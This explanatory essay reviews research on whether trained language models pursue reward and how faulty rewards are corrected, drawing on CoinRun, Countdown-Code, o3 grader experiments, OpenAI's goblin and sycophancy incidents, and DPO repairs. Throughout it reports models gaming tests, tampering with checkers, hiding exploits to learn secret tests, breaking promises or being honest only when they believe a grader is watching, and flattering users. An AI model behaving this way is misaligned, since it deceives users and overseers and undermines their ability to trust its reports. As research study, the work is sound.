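Here $V$ is the expected total reward. A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels where the regret is high, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps supplying such levels until the mouse goes to the cheese.

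In the ideal case, this works whatever the substitute goal is. A policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

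Real adversaries have to find the levels and estimate the regret. The most capable adversary in the experiments could edit levels and got the exact best score from a separate solver. It prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, even 1 in 100,000. A version that estimated the best score from the policy's own experience did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. High scores rarely happen by chance in levels with few chests, so this version had a poor basis for estimating regret.

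Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels the adversary finds. This is reasonable for cheese in a maze, but a reward model learned from human comparisons is least reliable on unusual inputs. An adversary that searches for situations where the policy seems to miss a lot of reward might find ones where the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, and the policy would then learn the reward model's mistakes.

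### Goals left over from earlier training

The policies in these games began training without any goals. A language model is trained in several stages, and it may carry goals from one stage into the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this in mazes containing objects of different colours and shapes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. A policy received a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 policies to pursue one object each, then trained copies of each to pursue a second object, which produced another 96 policies.

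Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the policy reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes that the policy had never seen. Nothing in training had favoured consistent choices between such objects, but the choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that a policy chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability $\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the rest.

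Developers fit this same formula to human comparisons when they train a reward model. Brown and Young in effect fitted a reward model to the policy's choices, and that model contained many preferences that the training reward did not specify.

Those preferences depended on the whole training history. Shape generally influenced them more than colour. Policies stayed attracted to features of the first object after the second stage, even if the second object didn't share them. When a feature appeared in both stages, the preference for it grew stronger and inhibited the learning of new preferences. For instance, if a policy trains on a red cross and then a black cross, the second stage mostly strengthens its pursuit of crosses, and it learns to value black much less than it would have without the shared shape. Reversing the order of the stages can change the result significantly.

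The pattern was regular enough that Brown and Young could build a simple model that predicts a policy's preferences from its sequence of training stages. In mazes at least, the complete record of training is much more informative about those preferences than the final reward alone.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model in which earlier training determines the effect of a later reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The model learned to imitate two characters in equal proportions. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite.

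Reinforcement learning on label A only, with a reward for correct answers, then raised the model's accuracy under label A from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were the same, because the model had come to answer as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses under label B. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob and ruined its performance under label A.

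The reward depended only on whether answers were correct. The model already had two ways of getting it, and training increased the share of whichever one worked on the training questions. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in an idealized mixture of this kind, the policies with the highest average reward on the training tasks come to dominate. If several policies tie for the highest, those that were already more common grow faster, as in the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe.

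In another version, the label was a year between 2024 and 2027. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's answers on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its answers on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept updating such a model would always see it improve on the latest training data and fail on tasks from later years.

The researchers planted these characters deliberately, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. A less contrived case comes from *Countdown-Code*, which gives language models a mathematical puzzle and lets them tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models could learn to tamper from fine-tuning on example solutions, even when as few as 1% of them contained tampering. Models can therefore begin reinforcement learning with a habit nobody meant to teach, and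 a reward that depends on the checker will favour it.

### When every rewarded answer is correct

The language-model counterpart of CoinRun is a multiple-choice task in which the right answer is always A. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on them. The models earned one reward for choosing the correct option and another for formatting the answer correctly. In one set of runs the correct option was always A, and in the other its position varied. The test used 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

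In Llama 3.1 8B, training with the correct answer at option A cut accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised the share of A answers from 26% to 94%. Qwen 2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time, but the larger Qwen models kept high accuracy with the same reward and questions. Solving the problem and choosing A both earned the reward, and which one a model learned depended on the model. Size alone didn't predict this, since the Llama model has more weights than one of the Qwen models that stayed accurate.

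Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen 2.5 3B correctly worked out that one juice box costs 2 dollars more than another (option D), but then answered A. A strict check of the final number in the reasoning found this kind of mismatch in 19% of the model's test answers. Another language model, asked to judge whether the reasoning supported the right solution, found the mismatch in 66%. When the same model was trained on shuffled options, the two figures were 0% and 6%.

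The training design may have made this split easier to learn. In the first stage, the model wrote only an answer letter. It then gave its answer before its reasoning, and it reasoned first only in the last stage. These stages can't fully explain the split, though, because the models trained on shuffled options went through them too.

The habit also spread to questions unrelated to mathematics. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B to help choose between two careers, killing people for money and honest work. After training with the answer at A, the model recommended killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, up from 4% before this training, and in none when it was option B. The model had acquired a preference for the letter A, but an evaluator who saw only the version with killing as option A might have concluded that it had acquired murderous values.

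Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B still recommended killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A, and in two of its three training runs it still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions. The general-knowledge test had only 50 questions and the career test was a single prompt, so these results are suggestive at best. They do show why recovering the training score doesn't establish that the goal has changed.

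In the mathematics experiment, the training questions were too uniform to separate the right goal from the wrong one. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that a model can learn to game tests even when the training and evaluation questions come from the same source. The model, GPT-4o-mini, had to write short programs. Each prompt included some tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by handling the wrong test as a special case. In the post, any such program counts as a hack.

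The experimenters told the model to pass the tests by any means, which led it to hack in 28% of its answers. They discarded every hack, checked the remaining programs by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them with the instruction to pass the tests removed from the prompts. On new problems, the model then hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in, fine-tuning on honest programs reduced hacking.

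The honest programs came with written reasoning, much of it about tests. The reasoning included a mention of tests in 50% of cases, a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and a remark that one was wrong in 20%. The model apparently learned to produce reasoning about passing tests without being prompted to, and that reasoning sometimes ended in a hack.

Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target and who mentored this project, regards the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever steps led to the rewarded answer. A commenter on the post pointed out that this view combines two claims. The first is that training on a text makes similar text more likely, so it isn't surprising that reasoning about tests became more common. The second is that training strengthens the internal steps that produced the answer. This is a stronger claim, since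 the weights could change in some other way that makes the same words more likely. The experiment supports the first claim much more directly.

The result is also tentative because the training set had only 146 examples and the experimenters used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They hadn't trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. When they trained other OpenAI models on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The labels were the same in both cases, so the context in which a model earns approval can affect what it learns from that approval.

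### Policies that follow their grader

None of these policies seems to have pursued reward itself. The CoinRun policy received only the screen as input, so it had no way to represent its reward, and a preference for the letter A has even less to do with reward. The same reasoning doesn't apply to large language models, because they contain a good deal of information about how developers train and grade them.

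*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This category is much broader than that of reward optimizers, which would also have to interfere with the reward signal.

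If a model follows its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. A capable model may not believe a prompt that states the grader's preference, or may recognize it as a test, so the researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treated a claim as established fact. Marks and colleagues (2025) had earlier used such documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly.

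A single claim turned out not to be enough. When the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain programming style, it adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law. A model that learns of a grader's preference could similarly infer that users share it. The researchers therefore taught each model two opposing claims, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They taught a second copy the reverse and compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks, on a log-odds scale:

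$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of programs that use double quotation marks in the output of the copy that learned that the grader prefers them, and $p_2$ is the same share for the copy that learned that users prefer them. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think they had trained this version less successfully, and the original model already favoured the grader. A small gap is therefore weak evidence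 about what a model pursues, and changes in the gap during training are more informative.

They measured such changes in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, using four copies saved during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later copies sided more often with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. How often they sided with one of the other parties over another changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in short programming tasks and in a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less consistent in two other main sets.

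Programming style is trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by using that tool. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences, one for honesty and the other for completing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

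| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grows from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The late copy was honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task done. An evaluator who saw only that condition would have had no reason to doubt its honesty.

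Some of this could be an effect of the method. The invented documents about graders might have been more persuasive or easier to recall than those about other parties, though Højmark and colleagues matched them for length, number and tone. A later copy might also absorb documents better or reason for longer, but the researchers found that none of these explanations adequately accounted for the rise. The results come from copies of o3 without safety training, so they don't establish how a released model behaves.

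Training a model to game its tests can also make it follow the grader's preferences more. The researchers applied their method to two models that others had trained to game tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A model can learn a particular trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without following the grader's preferences much more than before.

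Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which training on overt reward gaming also increased misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting partly remedies this by changing the training prompt so that the gaming no longer conflicts with what the developers appear to want. The misbehaviour then spreads less, even though the reward stays the same. Conversely, in the experiment with perfect labels, removing the request to pass the tests made hacking spread more. In both cases, what a model learned from a reward depended on how the prompt described the task.

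### Reward optimizers and the evidence so far

The late copy of o3 is the strongest evidence here that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that follows its grader. In the promise task, it did what it believed the grader wanted in 87% of runs in one condition and 91% in the other. Both rates exceed the 70% in Turner's test for a reward optimizer. But the model had no chance to alter its reward in either honesty test, so we can't tell from these results whether it is a reward optimizer.

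Early evidence that language models tamper with their reward is limited. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, starting with easily discovered kinds of gaming, such as flattery, and moving on to rarer, more blatant ones. They then found attempts to change the reward itself in only a tiny share of trials. More recent models do target the systems that score them. Some copies of o3 frequently searched for the grading program and read it. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR, an organization that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

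A policy that aims only to pass tests has reason to read a grader's code or extract hidden tests, even if it would never change the recorded score. These findings count against the prediction that trained policies won't acquire goals related to how they are scored, but they don't show that a policy would choose a higher recorded score over everything else.

Policies that follow a grader and policies that pursue a substitute goal pose different problems for claim (c). The CoinRun policy pursues something that isn't in the reward at all, so someone who understood the reward perfectly would still predict the wrong behaviour. The late copy of o3 fits claim (c) better, since someone who knew what its grader rewarded could have predicted its behaviour in the promise task quite well. But such a prediction is reliable only if the model has accurate beliefs about the grader and thinks that one is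 watching. Otherwise, it is unclear what the model would do, because the grader's approval no longer gives it a target.

The remedies differ too. Placing coins randomly works because running right then fails in some levels. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward in every level, so adding more varied levels creates no training pressure to change it. To put that policy at a disadvantage, developers would have to find cases where its predictions are wrong, and training on those cases might only make the predictions more accurate.

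These experiments don't show which kind of policy a given training run will produce. The game policies and the small models that learned to choose A used whatever simple pattern was available. o3 followed the grader more as reinforcement learning continued, which fits the critics' argument that stronger training favours policies that track reward. But Kimi K2.5 changed much less than gpt-oss-120b when both were trained to game tests, and the larger Qwen models didn't adopt a shortcut that smaller ones did. A model's characteristics before training seem to matter at least as much as how long it is trained.

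### Why stated reasons don't settle the motive

In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late copies of o3 reasoned explicitly about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They must therefore have taken at least some of those actions without stating any reasoning about the grader.

Researchers can sometimes find thoughts in a model's internal state that are missing from its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal state of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better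 evidence than a written statement because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

Models can also write about a motive that doesn't determine their action. In the experiment with perfect labels, a third of the honest programs came after a stated intention to pass the tests, but none of them treated the faulty test specially. A model's conclusion can fail to determine its answer even in simple arithmetic, as with the Qwen model that calculated the right price but answered A. Any explanation of that answer based on the model's calculation would have been false.

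Explicit tests of motive are especially hard to interpret, because a model can work out what the test is for. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another model decided the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both would pass a test that only checked whether the model resisted the grader, but at least the first was trying to please a grader.

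*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. The paper treats this rate as a lower bound on test awareness, since a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Changing a model's beliefs avoids relying on the model's own account of its motives, but leaves open whether it seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or, as in deceptive alignment, to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of model adjust their behaviour to what they believe the grader rewards. To separate them, researchers would have to convince a model that the grader's verdict no longer affects anything it might care about, and then see whether it still tries to please the grader.

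## Whether correcting the reward corrects the system

Claim (d) is that changing the reward model changes the system in the way people intended. When the reward acts only through training, developers have to notice a fault in the policy's behaviour, trace it to the reward, change the reward, retrain the policy from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights), and test whether the fault has gone. The old behaviour can survive at any of these steps. In the best case, though, a very small change to the reward reverses what a system aims at.

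### A reversed sign

The clearest example was an accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices were enough to train a good reward model. Labellers preferred the resulting policy's text to the original model's 88% of the time. The policy was trained to maximize

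$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\rho$ is the original language model. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL penalty.

While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write only that kind of text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

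The explicit text was fluent. Ziegler and colleagues write that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that it didn't here because the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. They don't give the algebra, but the two reversals probably cancelled out for the penalty. Reversing $R$ gives $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language. If the penalty inside $R$ already has the wrong sign, reversing $R$ gives $-r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$ instead. The penalty then works normally, and only the reward model's score is reversed.

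Suppose only three continuations are possible. One is cheerful and scores 1, one is offensive and scores −1, and one is gibberish and scores 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policies are as follows.

| Continuation | Original model | Correct training | All of $R$ reversed | Only $r$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Offensive | 49.9% | 1.8% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 0.03% | 100% | 0.03% |

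When all of $R$ is reversed, gibberish scores highest because it is rare. A policy that always writes it gets $0.5 \times \log 1000$, or about 3.45, from the reversed penalty, while a policy that always writes the offensive continuation gets only about 1.35 in total.

This is good evidence for claims (d) and (a). The base model and the human judgements were the same, and a sign error gave the policy the opposite aim without damaging its ability to write. The reward model and the policy were also separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to make them share weights but failed, because they had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model but 2 million training episodes for the policy.

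However, the reward model didn't contain the whole objective. Labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a policy for positive sentiment without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The policy trained on the reversed reward learned to produce whatever the reward model scored lowest, rather than the sad stories that the opposite of "positive and happy" might suggest. Someone who had read the labelling instructions could have predicted this better than someone who knew only the name of the task.

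Correcting the signs and training again from the original GPT-2 was, in principle, a simple fix. A new run from that starting point inherits nothing from the faulty one. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that it is easy to retrain from the original model each time because human data is expensive and so will always be limited in volume.

### How the old behaviour can survive

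Corrections are rarely this easy. Developers are likely to notice a model that writes only explicit text, but they can miss a slight change in tone for months. There may also be nothing wrong with the reward, as in CoinRun, where developers would have had to change the levels instead.

Even after developers identify a fault in a reward model, new comparisons may not remove it. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove a difference that two small reward models had inherited from their base models. Developers can also overcorrect. If they label many flattering answers as bad, the new reward model might learn to penalize all warmth.

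When developers retrain a model with a corrected reward, the result depends heavily on which checkpoint they start from. Suppose a model originally used a certain phrase in 1% of its answers, and a faulty reward raised this to 20%. The developers fix the reward so that it no longer favours the phrase, then continue training from the faulty policy, using it as the reference for the KL penalty. Answers with and without the phrase now score the same, so the best policy uses the phrase as often as the reference does, and the rate stays at 20%. If they instead restart from the original model and use that as the reference, the rate stays at 1%.

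To bring the faulty policy back to 1%, the new reward has to penalize the phrase. The odds must fall by a factor of about 25, which requires a score difference of $\beta \log 25$, or about 0.32 when $\beta = 0.1$. So a reward that merely stops favoring a habit may not remove it. The developers may still prefer to continue from the faulty policy, because restarting would lose everything else it has learned since the point they restart from.

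Retraining may also be less permanent than it looks. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour gives a lower loss than training it forwards. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models trained on more aligned data behave better at first but deteriorate faster under fine-tuning in the opposite direction. But *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that beneficial behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can persist under adversarial pressure. A policy could also resist a correction strategically, through deceptive alignment. The findings from these papers are about how well training lasts in general, and they don't establish how often repairing a faulty reward fails.

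The final check can miss a habit that survived the correction if it uses only the kind of prompt where developers first saw the fault. It can also mislead if the policy follows its grader, as the late copy of o3 did in the honesty tests.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a correction that went wrong in several of these ways. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked OpenAI to include those words in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI began another analysis only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

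The new analysis found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting gave the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which included undercutting pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

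This didn't prove that the reward was at fault, since a request for playful language could produce goblins by itself. OpenAI therefore took outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning and used Codex, its programming tool, to compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs with the creature words higher.

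A separate reward made this diagnosis possible. The model's answers alone couldn't have distinguished a habit learned from the reward from one that came from pretraining or from the system prompt. Because each reward signal gave its own scores, OpenAI could check which of them favoured the words. (OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy signal came from a learned reward model or from a grader with written instructions. It also doesn't report how much higher the scores were.)

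Identifying the cause did not immediately end the habit, partly because it had spread. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand without it. The same weights produce the answers in both cases, and nothing in a policy-gradient update confines its effects to the prompt that led to the reward. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training, although the parallel increases do not prove this.

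The habit also got into the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the text its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Rewarded answers that mentioned goblins could become examples, which would train the model to write more such answers, and some of those could become examples too. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Once the habit was in this data, it could persist even if the reward that started it was completely removed.

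Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, deliberately produced a similar habit. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning collection to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts in a collection of comparisons, they added pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned goblins. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on both collections, mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts, which suggests that a small amount of contaminated data can have a large effect. Bhalla and colleagues contaminated the fine-tuning examples as well because preference training can hardly teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows beforehand. The reuse of model-written text therefore matters especially, because it can supply later training with examples of behaviour it would otherwise lack.

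OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that most often led the model to mention goblins, but left the model itself unchanged. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested the model in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users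 who want the model to mention goblins, which suggests that the model still had the habit.

### The flattering update

OpenAI eventually identified a single reward signal as the source in the goblin case, but an earlier fault in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, seems to have come from a combination of changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update released in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

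The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

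This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings score them 0 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.55. If they make up 50%, the scores are 0.50 and 0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both answers equally likely at the start, the best policy gives the honest answer 82% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second. Inspecting each signal separately would not reveal the change, because only the weights are different.

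OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. It also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. The update had added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, so a policy that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in this test. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

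OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

A rollback was the obvious remedy because OpenAI could restore a version it knew was better behaved without knowing which change had caused the flattery or how to rebalance the reward signals. To retrain the model, it would have needed at least a plausible answer to both questions, and then a new round of tests that could detect sycophancy. The rollback also removed whatever was good about the update. OpenAI said afterwards that it would correct the reward for a later model by revising how it collected feedback and giving more weight to long-term satisfaction.

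A rollback would have been less attractive for the goblins. The habit had grown over several model generations, so an older model with few goblins would also have been less capable. A rollback replaces the whole policy, so it is most useful when developers discover a fault soon after it appears.

Neither of these cases refutes claim (d). The rewards changed how the models behaved, often more widely than OpenAI intended. But the effects of changing a reward were hard to predict, and removing a reward did not undo its effects on models already trained with it or on text shaped by it.

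### The same correction without a reward model

With DPO, developers have no separate reward model to audit or repair. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, still carried out every step of a correction on a DPO-trained model, OLMo 2 7B. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, has released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that it had refused before.

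To find the cause, they gave the checkpoint from before DPO a harmful answer and a harmless one to each of 150 prompts, and took the difference between its average internal states for the two. They averaged these differences to get one direction that represented the fault. Then they computed the same kind of difference for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training comparisons, and ranked the comparisons by how closely their directions matched that of the fault.

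In the comparisons at the top of the list, the prompts were harmful requests, and the answer that complied was labeled better than the one that refused. Nobody had planted these examples. Twenty language models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. Xiao and Aranguri corrected the data in different ways and retrained the policy from the checkpoint before DPO each time.

| Change to the comparisons | Harmful answers | Maths score |
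|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| Remove 30,000 at random | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| Remove the 30,000 ranked highest | 2.86% | 72.9% |
| Reverse the labels of 30,000 at random | 4.96% | 68.5% |
| Reverse the labels of the 30,000 ranked highest | 1.66% | 68.2% |

Removing the highest-ranked comparisons reduced harmful answers much more than removing random ones, which is good evidence that the method found a real cause. Reversing the labels of the highest-ranked comparisons reduced harmful answers further, but reversing random labels helped too, so some of that improvement didn't depend on finding the right comparisons. Reversing labels also lowered the maths score. The experiment covers one fault in one family of models, and even the best correction in the table left some harmful answers.

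Developers can therefore find a fault without a reward model, and doing so may not be expensive. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all the comparisons cost about $30, compared with $500 for having a language model rate them. Developers could look for a goblin habit even more simply, by counting how often "goblin" appears in preferred and rejected answers. Bhalla and colleagues used the features of a sparse autoencoder to search comparisons for many such patterns at once. For broad groups of features, the differences between preferred and rejected answers predicted most of the variation in how the model changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$), but predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$).

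An audit like OpenAI's would be harder, however. OpenAI compared the scores that each of several reward signals gave to text the model had just written, but a collection of comparisons contains no scores for new text. Developers could compute the policy's implicit reward, but that reward reflects what the policy learned from all the comparisons together, including any mistakes. Unless they had recorded where each comparison came from, they couldn't easily tell whether a preference for goblins came from people who wanted playful answers or from people who wanted correct ones.

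Changing the objective can be almost as easy in both systems. With a separate reward, developers can reduce the influence of user ratings by changing one number. With DPO, they can remove comparisons or give them less weight, if they know which ones to change. They can also correct the implicit reward during training. Bhalla and colleagues describe replacing a reward $r$ with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, s(x,y)$$

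where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In DPO, developers can subtract this term from the policy's log ratio. When Bhalla and colleagues did this for goblins and four other planted traits, such as overconfidence, each trait became substantially less common than in the uncorrected model. The developers still need a reliable measure of the trait, which they would also need in order to correct a separate reward model.

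During retraining, a corrected reward model can also score whatever the new policy writes. If the policy starts mentioning pigeons instead of goblins, and the reward model has learned to penalize irrelevant creatures in general, training will discourage the pigeons too. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answers, so developers may have to collect new comparisons before it can directly discourage a new habit.

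The choice of checkpoint and the quality of the final tests matter just as much without a reward model. A rollback also works the same way, since it restores a policy and doesn't use a reward. DPO saves developers from refitting a reward model, but they still have to retrain the policy. Every correction to OLMo 2 required a complete new DPO run, so Xiao and Aranguri tested their method on only one of the faults they had found.

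## Systems that consult the reward while they act

Some designs compute a reward during each decision, so a change to the reward affects the next answer without retraining. These designs are the most literal version of the separation argument, because the objective and the competence are in separate parts that both operate at run time.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest such design is best-of-n sampling, which has three steps:

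1. The policy writes $n$ independent answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

The program picks whichever of the $n$ answers the reward model scores highest. No weights change, and only the order of the scores matters. Anyone who has the answers and the reward model can predict the choice with certainty. The dispute about whether trained policies pursue reward doesn't affect this step, because the program picks the highest score by design.

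Suppose 1% of the policy's answers have the trait that the reward model ranks highest. The system returns an answer with that trait unless all $n$ draws lack it, so it does so with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 15% for $n = 16$ and 63% for $n = 100$. If developers switch to a reward model that ranks a different trait highest, the system favours that trait from the next prompt onwards.

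Some corrections become very easy and don't require retraining the model or choosing a checkpoint. For example, a faulty reward had spread the phrase to 20% of one model's answers. If a new reward ranks answers without the phrase higher, best-of-4 sampling returns the phrase only when all four sampled answers contain it, which happens 0.16% of the time.

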